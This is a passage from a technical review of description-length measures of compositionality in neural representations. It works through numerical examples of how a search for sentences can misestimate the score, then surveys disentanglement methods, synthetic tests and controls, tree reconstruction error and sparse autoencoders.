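A language that predicts each symbol from the previous ones can remove most of this error. If it gives each copy a probability of 0.99, the 16,000 copies take about 230 bits instead of 53,000, and C returns to 1.41. Learning the pattern also takes bits, and if the prequential code used 5,000 for this, C would be 1.45. The sentences are identical in all three cases, so the score can be wrong even when the sentences contain exactly the right information.

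Suppose the search reduces ten words to five by pairing them at random and giving each pair one table row, halfway between the two correct rows. The predictions are then off by about 0.71, and each number needs 8.19 correction bits instead of 2.02. This shortens the sentences by 16,000 bits but lengthens the corrections by almost 400,000 bits, so the total exceeds the 556,000 bits needed to list the numbers without any sentences. If the semantics stores a separate standard deviation for each number in each row, the total falls to roughly 503,000 bits, but C rises to only about 1.08.

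### Moving the noise into the sentences

The last program in the table is the most troubling because its total is almost the same as the generating program's. Its sentences contain the usual 16 words, followed by 64 symbols that give the noise in each number, from −6 to +6 grid steps. The semantics adds this noise to its prediction. If the language encodes each value according to its frequency, a noise symbol takes 2.02 bits on average and shortens the correction by the same amount.

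A program can also do this for only some of the numbers. If symbols can have different meanings in different positions, a vocabulary of 13 is almost always enough:

| Symbols per sentence | Numbers with noise symbols | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 53,200 | 129,800 | 1.41 |
| 32 | 16 | 85,500 | 97,500 | 1.88 |
| 48 | 32 | 117,900 | 65,100 | 2.81 |
| 64 | 48 | 150,300 | 32,700 | 5.59 |
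| 80 | 64 | 182,700 | 350 | about 525 |

Every row totals about 183,000 bits. The remaining differences come from the rules, such as the instruction to add the noise to the prediction, and probably amount to a few dozen bits. Formally, the definition still selects the shortest program, but which program is shortest may depend on the programming language.

The choice of language might change K(Z) by only 50 bits out of 183,000, but those 50 bits can make the difference between a C of 1.41 and one in the hundreds.

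The newer definition breaks ties by choosing the simplest model, but that rule doesn't settle this case. In a blog post about that definition, Elmoznino (2025) points out that one of the tied models always puts all its probability on the data, leaving nothing else to encode.

The rule would reject this model, and also a semantics that contains a compressed copy of Z. But the generating program and the program with noise symbols define the same probability distribution over vectors, so they are equally simple as models of the data. Both the choice of words and the noise count as randomness in that model, and the rule doesn't determine which randomness belongs in the sentences. Comparing the combined lengths of the language and the semantics instead would probably favor the generating program, but again by only a few dozen bits. Neither the paper nor the blog post discusses this case.

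### When the definition prefers the noise symbols

For other kinds of noise, the program with noise symbols can be clearly shorter. Elmoznino and colleagues use a normal distribution for the corrections "for simplicity", but the language can use any distribution. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of ten grid steps and follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. Encoding it with a normal distribution with the same standard deviation takes about 0.10 bits more per number than encoding it with the Laplace distribution.

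For 64,000 numbers, noise symbols would shorten the program by about 6,700 bits. C would then be around 1,000, instead of 1.15 with the noise in the corrections. This score would not be a search error, because the definition selects the program with noise symbols. Allowing other distributions in the corrections would remove this advantage, but the two programs would again be almost equal in length.

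The same trick can raise the score even when Z has no parts. Suppose Z consists of 1,000 vectors, each made of 64 independent, normally distributed numbers. A program without sentences takes 556,000 bits and scores 1. A program with one symbol for each of the roughly 900 values on the grid can write each vector as a sentence of 64 symbols. It also takes about 556,000 bits, but its semantics only converts symbols into numbers. If that rule takes 50 bits, C is about 11,000.

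The high score would measure the number of stored digits more than any structure in the representation, though one could defend it by saying that the 64 numbers vary independently and combine freely. It also contradicts the paper's claim that smooth, continuous representations score low because discrete symbols can only approximate them. At finite precision, a long enough sentence can state every digit exactly.

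### Limits on sentence length and vocabulary size

Limits on M and |V| would rule out these programs. If sentences can have at most 16 symbols from a vocabulary of ten, each sentence can carry at most 53 bits. In the worked example, the words already use all 53, leaving none for the noise. Limiting only sentence length or only vocabulary size isn't enough, because the other can increase to compensate.

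The paper requires M and |V| to be finite but doesn't explain how to choose them for a trained network. The synthetic tests use the values that generated the data. In an appendix, Elmoznino and colleagues vary M and |V| together, but they generate new data for each combination, so the results show how C changes with the representation. To choose M and |V| for a search, we would need to know how C changes with them when the representation stays the same.

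The limits on sentence length and vocabulary size can change C substantially. Suppose each vector is a linear function of four normally distributed numbers, plus the same noise as in the worked example, and the semantics stores the 256 coefficients. With four symbols per sentence and a vocabulary of about 2,000, a sentence can give each number in steps of 0.0045, which is about the best step size. C is then 1.29, not far below the score of the worked example. If the vocabulary has only ten symbols, each number has ten possible levels, so the corrections grow and C falls to 1.03. A vocabulary of ten is enough if sentences can have 16 symbols, because a sentence can then use four decimal digits for each number.

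So a score of 1.29 or 1.03 for this representation depends as much on the search limits as on the activations. Anyone who reports C should also report the largest M and |V| that the search allowed.

### Errors from local optima

A search can miss the best program even when it is able to find it. In the worked example, k-means may leave one codebook entry halfway between two parts, which gives a fifth of the pieces large errors. If each symbol has its own standard deviation, the corrections grow to about 208,000 bits. This brings the total to about 262,000 bits, and C falls from 1.41 to 1.25.

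Codebook collapse usually lowers C too, but other local optima can raise it. C will be too high if the encoder uses redundant symbols and the language doesn't capture the redundancy. It will also be too high if the symbols encode noise, even if the language is perfect.

### Errors from a restricted search space

Other errors arise because the search can't express the best program. A memoryless language can't exploit repeated words, so A is too large and C too high. A vocabulary of five words is too small for ten parts, so B is too large and C too low. Semantics that can only place pieces side by side also makes B too large and C too low when a rotation has spread every part over the whole vector. Restricting the language tends to raise the score, and restricting the semantics tends to lower it.

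Some restrictions lower C only a little. If sentences in the worked example can have at most eight symbols, each symbol has to replace two words, so the vocabulary needs 100 symbols. The sentences take the same number of bits as before, but the table grows from 350 bits to about 7,000, so C falls to 1.39. With at most four symbols per sentence, the vocabulary would need 10,000 symbols, and the complete table would contain more numbers than Z.

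### Errors from the assumed form of the program

Even a perfect search over all four-part programs would miss a shorter program of another form. The language, p_w, describes each sentence separately, which is reasonable if the rows of Z are independent samples, as Elmoznino and colleagues assume. But consecutive frames of a video produce similar activations, so a program that described them together could be shorter.

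Suppose that each sentence in the worked example differs from the previous one in a single word. A program that stores only the changes needs about 7.2 bits per row, 4 for the position and 3.2 for the new word, while the four-part program needs 53. Using the four-part program raises the total from about 137,000 bits to 183,000, and C from 1.06 to 1.41. The representation looks more compositional than it is because all the wasted bits are in the sentences.

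Elmoznino and colleagues rely on a high estimate of K(Z) to identify a representation without symbolic structure. This works for the independent normal numbers if the program has no sentences, because the estimate is then as high as for a plain listing and C is 1. But if the program writes the same numbers as digits, the estimate of K(Z) is just as high and C is about 11,000.

In the video example, the estimate of K(Z) is 34% too high but still only a third of the length of a plain listing, so it gives no warning that the form is wrong. A high K(Z) is also ambiguous, because the paper treats it as a sign of expressiveness, which is supposed to raise compositionality. Their argument is therefore a reasonable defense of K(Z) as a diagnostic, but not of C.

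K(Z) is more useful for this purpose when compared with the length of a description that doesn't use sentences. The generating program in the worked example saves 67% compared with listing the numbers, while the program that writes independent numbers as digits saves nothing. The comparison should also include stronger alternatives, such as codes that use the previous row or an autoencoder with continuous codes. If any of these gives a shorter description, the four-part form is missing structure, but some other form might still be better even if none of them does.

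### Comparing total lengths across restarts

The simplest check for local optima is to repeat the search from different starting points and compare the total description lengths. The researcher should keep the program with the shortest total, whatever its score. Averaging the scores would mix good programs with failed ones, and choosing the highest score would favor programs that waste bits on their sentences.

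If one run in ten finds the best program, 29 runs give a 95% chance of finding it at least once. In practice, nobody knows the success rate, and runs that agree may all have failed in the same way. Restarts also can't reveal a restricted search space or a wrong program form, because every run uses the same space and form.

The comparison requires measuring the language and the semantics the same way in every run. Writing every word twice makes the total 29% longer. A difference between learners could hide an error of this size, since three training techniques shortened a prequential code by 28% in the experiments by Bornschein and colleagues.

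Runs with almost equal totals but very different scores suggest a near-tie. In that case, the range of scores among the shortest programs is more informative than the score of the single shortest one. The range should include all programs whose totals differ by less than the measurement error.

### Sweeping the vocabulary size and the sentence length

Repeating the search with different limits on |V| and M shows whether the limits were too tight. For the worked example, with 16 symbols per sentence, the totals are:

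| Words in use | Total | C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 561,500 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 183,000 | 1.41 |
| 20 | about 189,000 | about 1.58 |

The program with 20 words splits each correct word according to the sign of the noise in one number, as in the earlier example of an encoder trained without a prior. The total is three times too long with five words, which makes the error obvious, but only about 3% too long with 20, even though C is much too high. Sweeps of |V| are therefore better at detecting too few symbols than too many.

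Trying several values of M, the limit on the number of symbols, can be even less decisive. When M rises from 16 to 80, the total stays at 183,000 bits while C can rise from 1.41 to about 525. This pattern suggests that the extra symbols describe noise, so a researcher could use the smallest M at which the total stops falling. That would give the right answer here, but it adds a rule to the definition.

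### Reporting the terms separately

Reporting A and B separately makes it easier to see what went wrong. Writing every word twice and adding 16 noise symbols both give sentences of 32 symbols and scores between 1.8 and 1.9. But repeating the words doubles A and leaves B unchanged, while adding noise increases A by exactly as much as it reduces B.

Dividing B into semantics and corrections also helps identify the error. A program that gives each vector its own code and a program that uses five words instead of ten have similar totals and scores. Nearly all of B is semantics in the first program, which suggests memorization, while nearly all of it is corrections in the second, which suggests too few words or a poor encoder. If the division comes from a prequential code, the researcher should also test the decoder on new vectors, because the two ways of dividing that code can give opposite answers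 when the decoder memorizes.

The separate terms can also help distinguish words from noise symbols. In the worked example, each bit used for a word saves about 8 correction bits, because one word predicts four numbers, while each bit used for a noise symbol saves only one. A search could therefore minimize λA + B instead of A + B, with a weight λ slightly above 1. At a weight of 1.01, the generating program's total is about 1,300 bits lower than that of the program with 64 noise symbols. For the Laplace noise, a weight just above 1.02 is enough to make the generating program's total lower.

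The definition doesn't set the weight either, so it would be best to try several values. In the worked example, every weight between just above 1 and about 8 gives the same ten words and a score of 1.41. For the vectors that depend on four continuous numbers, raising the weight from 1 to 8 makes the best steps gradually coarser, and C falls from 1.29 to 1.19. A score that stays constant over a wide range of weights is evidence for distinct parts, whereas a gradual decline suggests that the symbols are only dividing up something continuous.

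## Tests on representations whose parts are known

We can test directly whether a description's symbols stand for the right parts by using data that a known program generated from known parts. The checks in the previous section can't show this because they compare one description with another. Machine-learning researchers run such tests in work on *disentanglement*. They train a network on images without labels for the factors that produced them, such as an object's color or the camera's height, and then check whether the network's code separates those factors.

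### Reconstruction, prediction and recovery

As Vuong notes, researchers haven't agreed on what makes a discrete representation good. A code can reconstruct the data perfectly and still mix up the parts. Suppose that two factors, color and size, have five levels each, numbered 0 to 4, and that all 25 combinations are equally common. Two symbols could describe them in any of these ways:

- **Renamed factors:** one symbol gives the size and the other the color, with the numbers shuffled.
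- **Sum and difference:** the symbols are color + size and color − size.
- **Remainders:** the symbols are the remainders of color + size and color + 2 × size after division by 5.

Each code determines both factors, so a decoder can reconstruct the data exactly. A linear probe, a simple classifier that adds a separate contribution from each symbol, can also recover both factors from the sum and difference. But renaming the symbols can't turn the sum into the color, because five combinations of the factors add up to 4. With the remainders, neither symbol on its own carries any information about either factor, so the probe does no better than chance.

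Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, measure recovery by *modularity*. For each factor i and symbol j, they calculate the share R_ij of the uncertainty about the factor that the symbol removes. With n factors and M symbols,

$$\text{modularity} = \frac{1}{1-1/n}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\max_i R_{ij}}{\sum_i R_{ij}}-\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

Modularity is 1 if every symbol is informative about only one factor, and 0 if every symbol is equally informative about all of them. When the symbols are the sum and difference of color and size, each symbol removes 29% of the uncertainty about color and 29% of the uncertainty about size, so modularity is 0.

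The table adds description lengths for 1,000 vectors of eight numbers, four for each factor, with the noise and precision of the worked example. The language is memoryless, and the semantics for the remainders stores all 25 combinations:

| Code | Linear probe | Modularity | Total bits | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed factors | 100% | 1 | 21,200 | 1.28 |
| Sum and difference | 100% | 0 | 22,500 | 1.36 |
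| Remainders | 20% | undefined | 22,500 | 1.26 |

A search can return entirely the wrong parts and still get nearly the right score. Here the wrong parts make the description only 6% longer and hardly change C. If the semantics for the remainders undid the arithmetic instead of storing a table, the difference in length would shrink to perhaps a few dozen bits.

### Why the data don't determine the factors

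The 25 two-symbol sentences can be assigned to the 25 combinations of color and size in 25! (about 1.6 × 10²⁵) ways. In all of them, the two symbols are independent and their values are equally common. Only 28,800 of these assignments merely swap the factors or rename their values. The symbols' statistics don't distinguish these from the rest, so discreteness alone doesn't solve the problem.

Continuous factors have the same problem. If two factors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new factors that are also independent and normal. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same data from the new factors. For other continuous distributions, one can first transform each factor to the same normal distribution and then rotate.

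Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that unsupervised learning can't recover independent factors without further assumptions. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) traces the result to a 1999 theorem by Hyvärinen and Pajunen. Even knowing the exact distribution of the factors doesn't help, because a smooth map can move points along contours of equal density without changing the distribution.

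These results allow any smooth decoder, however complicated. Description length adds an assumption by counting the bits for the semantics, which can rule out a decoder that needs a long rule to unscramble the factors. But it doesn't always single out the original factors. In the earlier example of vectors that depend linearly on four normal numbers, the semantics stores 256 coefficients and would need just as many after a rotation, so C would be the same.

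### What jumps in the density add

Barin-Pacela and colleagues divide each continuous factor into intervals and aim to recover only the interval a value falls in, not the exact value. With thresholds at 0.5 and 2, for example, the values 0.3, 1.1 and 3.7 become 0, 1 and 2.

The thresholds come from sudden jumps in the probability density. Suppose objects just above a certain size are five times as common as objects just below it, whatever their color. A smooth, invertible map stretches some regions and squeezes others, but it changes the density gradually, so it can't remove the jump or create a new one. The boundary may become curved in the data, but a learned map can straighten it again.

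Barin-Pacela and colleagues prove that this is enough to recover the intervals, up to the order of the factors and the direction of each scale. The theorem has several conditions:

- The map from factors to data is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- The possible combinations of factor values form one connected region.
- Each factor has at least one jump, at a value that doesn't depend on the other factors.
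- The jumps form a grid that satisfies a further technical condition, and there are no other jumps.

The factors don't have to be independent, which is useful because real factors rarely are. For example, bananas are usually yellow, and cows usually stand on grass.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply to truly discrete factors. It also assumes that the data distribution is known exactly, but a finite sample isn't enough to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. In the worked example, the normally distributed noise turns each discrete value into a narrow but smooth peak, so the density has no jumps and the theorem doesn't apply.

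*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, turns the theory into a training penalty called Cliff. Cliff estimates the density of each learned factor from the data and rewards slopes concentrated in a few places. It also compares pairs of factors and penalizes steep slopes in one that move when the other changes. A further term prevents degenerate solutions. Barin Pacela and colleagues report that Cliff outperformed the baselines on all the disentanglement benchmarks they tried.

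### Latent quantization

Hsu and colleagues rely on simplicity instead. Their quantized-latent autoencoder, QLAE, works like a product quantizer whose pieces are single numbers, each with its own codebook of ten values. They also apply strong *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the encoder and decoder weights during training. They conjecture that the simplest map from such an organized code to the data will be close to the true one. C(Z) rests on a similar assumption.

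Hsu and colleagues tested QLAE on four image collections with between six and nine known factors. Shapes3D shows simple objects in a room, MPI3D shows a real robot arm, Isaac3D shows a simulated one, and Falcor3D shows a single scene under varying light and camera positions. Every code had twice as many positions as factors. They tuned one setting per method and collection using two random seeds, then ran the best version with five more seeds.

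The baselines were an ordinary autoencoder, a VQ-VAE with 512 codebook entries, and three autoencoders with continuous codes and penalties meant to separate the factors (β-VAE, β-TCVAE and BioAE). The table gives modularity, measured on 10,000 images:

| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
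| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| BioAE | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| VQ-VAE with weight decay | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| QLAE, one shared codebook | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| QLAE, no weight decay | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

QLAE recovered the factors of Shapes3D almost perfectly, but did much less well on the real robot arm. The arm's horizontal and vertical positions have 40 values each. A codebook of ten is too small to give each value its own symbol, so the code has to spread each position over several symbols. Quantization also raised the average modularity of a different kind of model from 0.50 to 0.63. That model generates images from random codes and learns to recover the codes from the images.

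On Shapes3D, modularity was 0.41 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.95 for QLAE, but reconstruction and probing didn't reveal this difference. The autoencoder reconstructed the images better, with a PSNR of 37.3 against 32.9, and a linear probe could read the factors from either code almost perfectly (0.98 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1). Removing weight decay from QLAE raised the PSNR to 37.5 and lowered modularity to 0.69. This is the best evidence here that a preference for simple decoders helps find the right parts, though Hsu and colleagues write that they don't understand why their method works as well as it does.

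High modularity doesn't guarantee a correct description length, because several symbols can describe the same factor. Shapes3D contains one image for each of the 480,000 combinations of its six factors, so naming a combination takes 18.9 bits. QLAE's 12 symbols can take up to 39.9 bits. Describing a factor more than once can raise C, as writing every word twice did in the previous section.

The benchmarks also suit QLAE because their factors are discrete and their images have almost no noise. Hsu and colleagues worry that they may have tailored the method to such data. If they chose the best settings by modularity, the tuning also used the true factors, which are unknown for the activations of a trained network.

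### Objects with several properties

A scene with several objects needs a code that separates the objects as well as their properties. In *Neural Language of Thought Models*, Wu, Lee and Ahn (2024) divide an image into *slots*, one for each object, and each slot into *blocks*. Each block has its own codebook, which all the slots share, so one block can specialize in color and another in shape. A Transformer prior then learns which sequences of symbols occur.

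The model, NLoTM, was trained on computer-generated scenes. Each object in the "2D Sprites" images has one of 12 shapes and one of seven colors, while objects in the three-dimensional CLEVR-Hard images vary in shape, color, material, size and position. The model used six slots of eight blocks each for the sprites and four slots of 16 blocks each for CLEVR-Hard. Each codebook had 64 entries, so a single block couldn't have a separate symbol for each of CLEVR-Hard's 137 colors.

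Wu and colleagues checked recovery only by eye. In one CLEVR-Easy scene, they replaced one symbol at a time and decoded the result. Replacing the symbol in one block changed only the object's color, apart from occasional errors such as a vanishing cylinder. Replacing the symbol in another block changed both the object's position and size.

They also trained classifiers on the finished codes. In one task, the classifier had to find the object with a unique property among four sprites, and the test used shapes and colors that were missing from its own training data. In another, it had to work out a number from the properties of all the objects in a CLEVR-Hard scene, with new combinations of properties. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

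| Input to the classifier | Sprites, new shapes and colors | CLEVR-Hard, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE, symbols | 24.0 | 17.7 |
| VQ-VAE, codebook vectors | 55.6 | 18.8 |
| SysBinder, continuous code | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| NLoTM, symbols | 46.8 | 64.5 |
| NLoTM, codebook vectors | 99.1 | 71.2 |

Each pair of rows for the same model contains the same code in two forms, and the results differ greatly between them. Wu and colleagues suggest that two symbols may both stand for blue, which a classifier can tell if it sees their similar codebook vectors but not if it sees arbitrary labels. Another likely reason is that some symbols never appeared in the classifier's training data. Either way, the 99.1% doesn't show that each property has one symbol.

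The model also worked less well when it had more symbols than it needed. With three sprites per image, Wu and colleagues inspected 128 generated images for each setting and counted those that followed the rules of the data set:

| Blocks per object | FID | Correct images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.71 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 7.76 | 75.8% |
| 8 | 6.61 | 75.0% |
| 16 | 7.17 | 55.5% |
| 32 | 8.74 | 54.7% |

Increasing the number of blocks from eight to 16 hardly affected image quality, but far fewer images followed the rules. Wu and colleagues suspect that the prior, whose size they kept fixed, was too small for the longer sequences. A longer code may therefore be harder to predict even when the images look equally good. They report single values, with no measure of variation between seeds.

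### Long predictions from discrete symbols

In *Discrete JEPA*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2025) train an image code without reconstructing pixels. Their network receives part of an image and predicts its own internal representation of the hidden part. It summarizes the image in 8 or 32 symbols from a codebook of 1,024, and a second network learns to predict the symbols for future frames of a video.

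One data set shows a single object with one of four shapes and one of seven colors, and its color changes in a regular pattern. A linear probe read the correct color from the predicted symbols for all 200 steps. In the other data set, one of four balls lights up at each step in one of five colors. The only baseline was I-JEPA, a version of the method with continuous codes. It was more accurate at first but got steadily worse. After ten steps, the squared pixel error was 0.00003 for I-JEPA and 0.00046 for the discrete code. After 1,000 steps, it was 0.0146 for I-JEPA and 0.0029 for the discrete code.

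Discrete codes have an advantage here whether or not they recover the factors. A small error in a continuous prediction carries over to the next step and can grow, but choosing the correct symbol removes the error. A code that assigned an arbitrary symbol to each of the 20 combinations of ball and color would have the same advantage.

The code's 32 symbols, drawn from a codebook of 1,024, can carry 320 bits, far more than the 4.3 needed to name the ball and its color. Baek and colleagues didn't measure whether individual symbols matched individual factors, so neither the number of bits nor the accurate predictions show which parts the code contains.

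### A test with hidden sentences

To test a compression score, the known parts should generate the representation itself, so that the true description length is known too. The synthetic tables of Elmoznino and colleagues are suitable. For the worked example, the test would go as follows:

1. Generate Z from 1,000 known sentences and record the true total of 183,000 bits and the true C of 1.41.
2. Give the search only Z, and let it use more symbols and longer sentences than the generating program did.
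3. Run the search from several starting points and keep the shortest description.
4. Compare its total, its A and B, and its C with the true values.
5. Find the renaming of symbols that best matches the true sentences on half of the vectors, and count the matches on the other half.

Steps 4 and 5 detect different errors. A search that wrote every word twice would match the true symbols perfectly but return a C of 1.82. The remainder code for color and size would give nearly the right C but match the true symbols no better than chance. Matching on separate halves matters because the best of many renamings always fits the vectors used to choose it slightly too well.

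Measuring the true sentences with the same learned prior and decoder as the found ones also helps separate the sources of error. With the invented learning curve from the discussion of prequential coding, the true sentences would score 1.32 instead of 1.41. If the sentences found by the search scored 1.25, 0.09 of the error would come from measuring the semantics and 0.07 from the search.

The test should then become harder in stages. Rotating all the vectors would hide the boundaries between pieces, and giving meanings to pairs of symbols would add context-dependence. More noise would make the symbols harder to tell apart, but with too much noise even someone who knew the table would often choose the wrong row. The generating program must also remain the shortest known one, which rules out the chunks of four symbols.

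Each stage needs many generated tables, because a search that succeeds on ten out of ten could still have a true failure rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

The studies so far cover only parts of this test. Elmoznino and colleagues generated Z from known sentences but used those same sentences to calculate C. Hsu and colleagues hid the factors from the network but didn't count the bits. Neither paper compares a description length found by search with the true one.

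### Controls

The test also needs data without discrete parts, because a search that gives 1.41 for the worked example might give 1.41 for any data. One control is to draw 1,000 vectors from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as Z. This keeps the correlations between units but removes the clusters.

Coding these vectors without sentences would take roughly 536,000 bits. A symbol can't save more correction bits than the information it carries, so the shortest description has no sentences and C is 1. If the search has to use 16 symbols from a vocabulary of ten, C is still at most about 1.11. With looser limits, the search could write the numbers as digits, so the control also tests whether the limits on M and |V| are tight enough.

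Shuffling each column of Z separately would be a poor control. It would break the links between units, but each number would still be one of ten values plus noise. The data would have 64 independent parts per vector instead of 16, and C would rise to 2.64.

Another control has clusters but no reusable parts. Suppose that the sentences have two symbols, so that 100 sentences are possible, and compare a table that joins two pieces of 32 numbers with one that gives every sentence its own random vector:

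| Data | Total bits | C | C without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reusable pieces | 138,900 | 1.05 | 3.39 |
| 100 random vectors | 191,800 | 1.04 | 1.12 |

With noise, the scores are almost the same, although the totals differ by more than a third. A search should report the difference in length even where C does not reflect it.

Real activations are messier than any of these tables. A researcher could run a more realistic test by adding known parts to the activations of a trained network, for example one of ten stored vectors to each row, and checking whether the search finds them. The researcher would know the planted symbols but not the true C.

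The planted vectors must be large enough that describing them saves bits. Suppose the original activations behave like independent normal noise and there are 1,000 rows. If the planted vectors affect four units, their entries need a standard deviation about 1.6 times that of the noise for the symbols to save more bits than it takes to encode them and the table. If the vectors affect 64 units, about 0.46 times is enough. If the vectors are weaker than this, the shortest description leaves out the planted symbols, so a search that misses them hasn't made an error.

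## Measuring compositionality without searching for the sentences

Nobody has yet shown that a search can recover the sentences of even a simple synthetic table. Several measures of compositionality avoid all or part of this search, either by fixing part of the description in advance or by using a definition without sentences. They don't measure quite the same thing as C(Z).

### Scoring sentences that someone supplies

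Elmoznino and colleagues define a second score for *language systems*, in which every vector comes with a sentence from outside, such as a caption for the photograph that produced it. If W^L stands for these sentences, the score is

$$C^L(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z|W^L)}.$$

The denominator is the length of the simplest semantics for the given sentences plus the length of the corrections. A researcher can estimate this total by prequential coding, without training an encoder or a prior.

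With the true sentences of the worked example, the new score is 1.41, the same as C. Writing every word twice raised C to 1.82 but leaves the new score at 1.41, because the numerator is the shortest description of Z regardless of the sentences supplied. Noise symbols would still raise the new score, because they remove the noise from the denominator.

A low score shows only that these sentences describe Z badly. If the captions name colors and the network encodes only shapes, the score is 1 however neatly the shapes combine. The numerator, K(Z), is also a problem, because it is the quantity the search was supposed to find. Elmoznino and colleagues avoided this problem in one study by using objects whose complexity they could calculate, and in another by assuming that the complexity was the same for every language.

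### Languages from a communication game

In the first study, a speaker network and a listener network learned to communicate about 64 objects. Each object had two attributes with eight possible values each, and each sentence had two symbols from a vocabulary of eight. One symbol per attribute would have been enough to describe every object, but networks trained this way often settle on arbitrary sentences. *Iterated learning* is meant to prevent this by periodically resetting the networks and pretraining them on the previous generation's sentences, which favors languages that are easy to learn.

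Naming one of 64 objects takes 6 bits, so Elmoznino and colleagues set K(Z) to 64 × 6 = 384 bits. The ordinary language scored 1, the lowest possible value, and the language from iterated learning scored higher. A score of 1 means that knowing the sentences doesn't shorten the description at all. An arbitrary language has this score because its semantics is a table with 64 entries of 6 bits each. By the same count, a perfectly compositional language needs only 16 entries of 3 bits each and would score 8. Topological similarity ranked the two languages the same way, but its values have no clear meaning.

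A speaker that used the same sentence for every object would also score 1, so the score is informative only if the networks communicate successfully. The score also depends on how many times each object is counted. The 384 bits cover each object once, but the denominator was computed from 3,200 pairs, with 50 sentences per object. Listing the objects from all 3,200 pairs in random order would take about 19,000 bits. With that numerator, an arbitrary but consistent language would score about 50.

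### Captions in four languages

The second study used a translation model to translate 414,010 English photo captions into French, Spanish, German and Japanese. A multilingual embedding model then converted each sentence into a vector, as a stand-in for its meaning. Elmoznino and colleagues left English out of the comparison because they thought the embedding model had probably been trained on far more text in English than in the other languages.

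They assumed that all the languages were equally expressive, and so had the same K(Z), rather than estimating K(Z) for these vectors. This let them compare the languages but not give absolute scores. With German set to 1, the four languages scored about the same, and Japanese was slightly ahead. Topological similarity was near zero for most of them and −0.2 for Japanese.

Elmoznino and colleagues see this as support for the view that all natural languages are about equally compositional. The evidence is weak, because all four sets of sentences are translations of the same simple captions. The vectors also come from a network that computes them directly from the sentences, so the denominator measures how easily a new network can learn to imitate the embedding model. The new network started with the embedding model's word vectors and learned only its later layers from scratch, so the study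 measured how complicated it is to combine the words, but not how many bits the words themselves take.

### Tree reconstruction error

Another approach fixes the parts of each input and the rule for combining them. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, assumes that each input has a tree dividing it into basic parts, called primitives. The researcher chooses a rule for combining two vectors, such as addition, and a distance between vectors. An optimizer then adjusts one vector per primitive to bring the combinations as close as possible to the network's vectors. The average remaining distance is the *tree reconstruction error* (TRE), and a low value means high compositionality.

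Suppose a network represents four two-word phrases by vectors of two numbers. A milk train is a train that carries milk, but a gravy train is an easy way to make money. With addition as the rule and squared distance as the error, the best word vectors are milk = (0, 0), gravy = (4, 0), jug = (−1, 1) and train = (1, 3):

| Phrase | Actual vector | Sum of word vectors | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
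| milk jug | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| milk train | (0, 3) | (1, 3) | 1 |
| gravy jug | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 1 |
| gravy train | (6, 3) | (5, 3) | 1 |

The TRE is 1. If "gravy train" were at (2, 3), different word vectors would fit all four phrases exactly and the TRE would be 0. The idiom causes all the error, but the optimizer spreads it evenly over the four phrases. The exception would be easier to see with more data. With ten first words, ten second words and all 100 combinations, the prediction for "gravy train" would be off by 3.24, and no other prediction would be off by more than 0.36.

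Andreas ran a similar test on vectors of 100 numbers learned from newspaper text, using addition and a distance based on the angle between vectors. Phrases with a higher TRE tended to have lower human ratings for compositionality, but the correlation was modest, at −0.34. The phrases with the lowest TRE included "polo shirt" and "research project", and those with the highest included "lip service" and "nest egg".

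The rule has to be restricted, because if every input has its own tree, an unrestricted rule can store the right answer for each one and the error is always zero. This is the same problem as the memorizing decoder, and Andreas prevents it by limiting the rule's form instead of counting its bits. But a rule that is too simple misses real structure. Addition, for example, gives the same result for a green square and a blue triangle as for a green triangle and a blue square, because both are sums of the same four word vectors. For such cases, Andreas multiplies the two vectors by different learned matrices before adding them, so that order matters.

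TRE also has no counterpart to the numerator of C, so a representation that expresses nothing can get a perfect score. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks on a communication game and found that languages with low TRE had a smaller gap in performance between familiar and new objects. But these languages also tended to communicate worse, largely because many of them used the same message for everything. C would be close to 1 for such a language. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides TRE by its value for randomly assigned attributes, which partly corrects this problem. If the vectors are a constant plus noise, the true attributes explain them no better than random ones, and the ratio is about 1.

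Later work applies the same idea to language models. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) divides phrases according to annotated syntax trees and fits a function to predict each phrase's vector from the vectors of its two parts. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) learns such functions for the internal states of small Transformers. All these measures need someone to supply the parts. Andreas notes that without known trees, one would have to infer a grammar at the same time, which would make the search necessary again.

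### Sums of dictionary vectors

A third approach learns the parts but allows only one kind of semantics. A *sparse autoencoder* approximates each activation vector by a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, each multiplied by a strength. Interpretability researchers use these autoencoders widely because people can often say what an individual dictionary vector, or *feature*, stands for. In the terms used here, a sentence lists the active features and their strengths, and the semantics multiplies each feature by its strength and adds the results.

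Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, choose among such dictionaries by description length. If L₀ features are active, the dictionary has D_f entries and each strength takes b bits, the sentence takes at most about

$$L_0\,(b + \log_2 D_f)\ \text{bits}.$$

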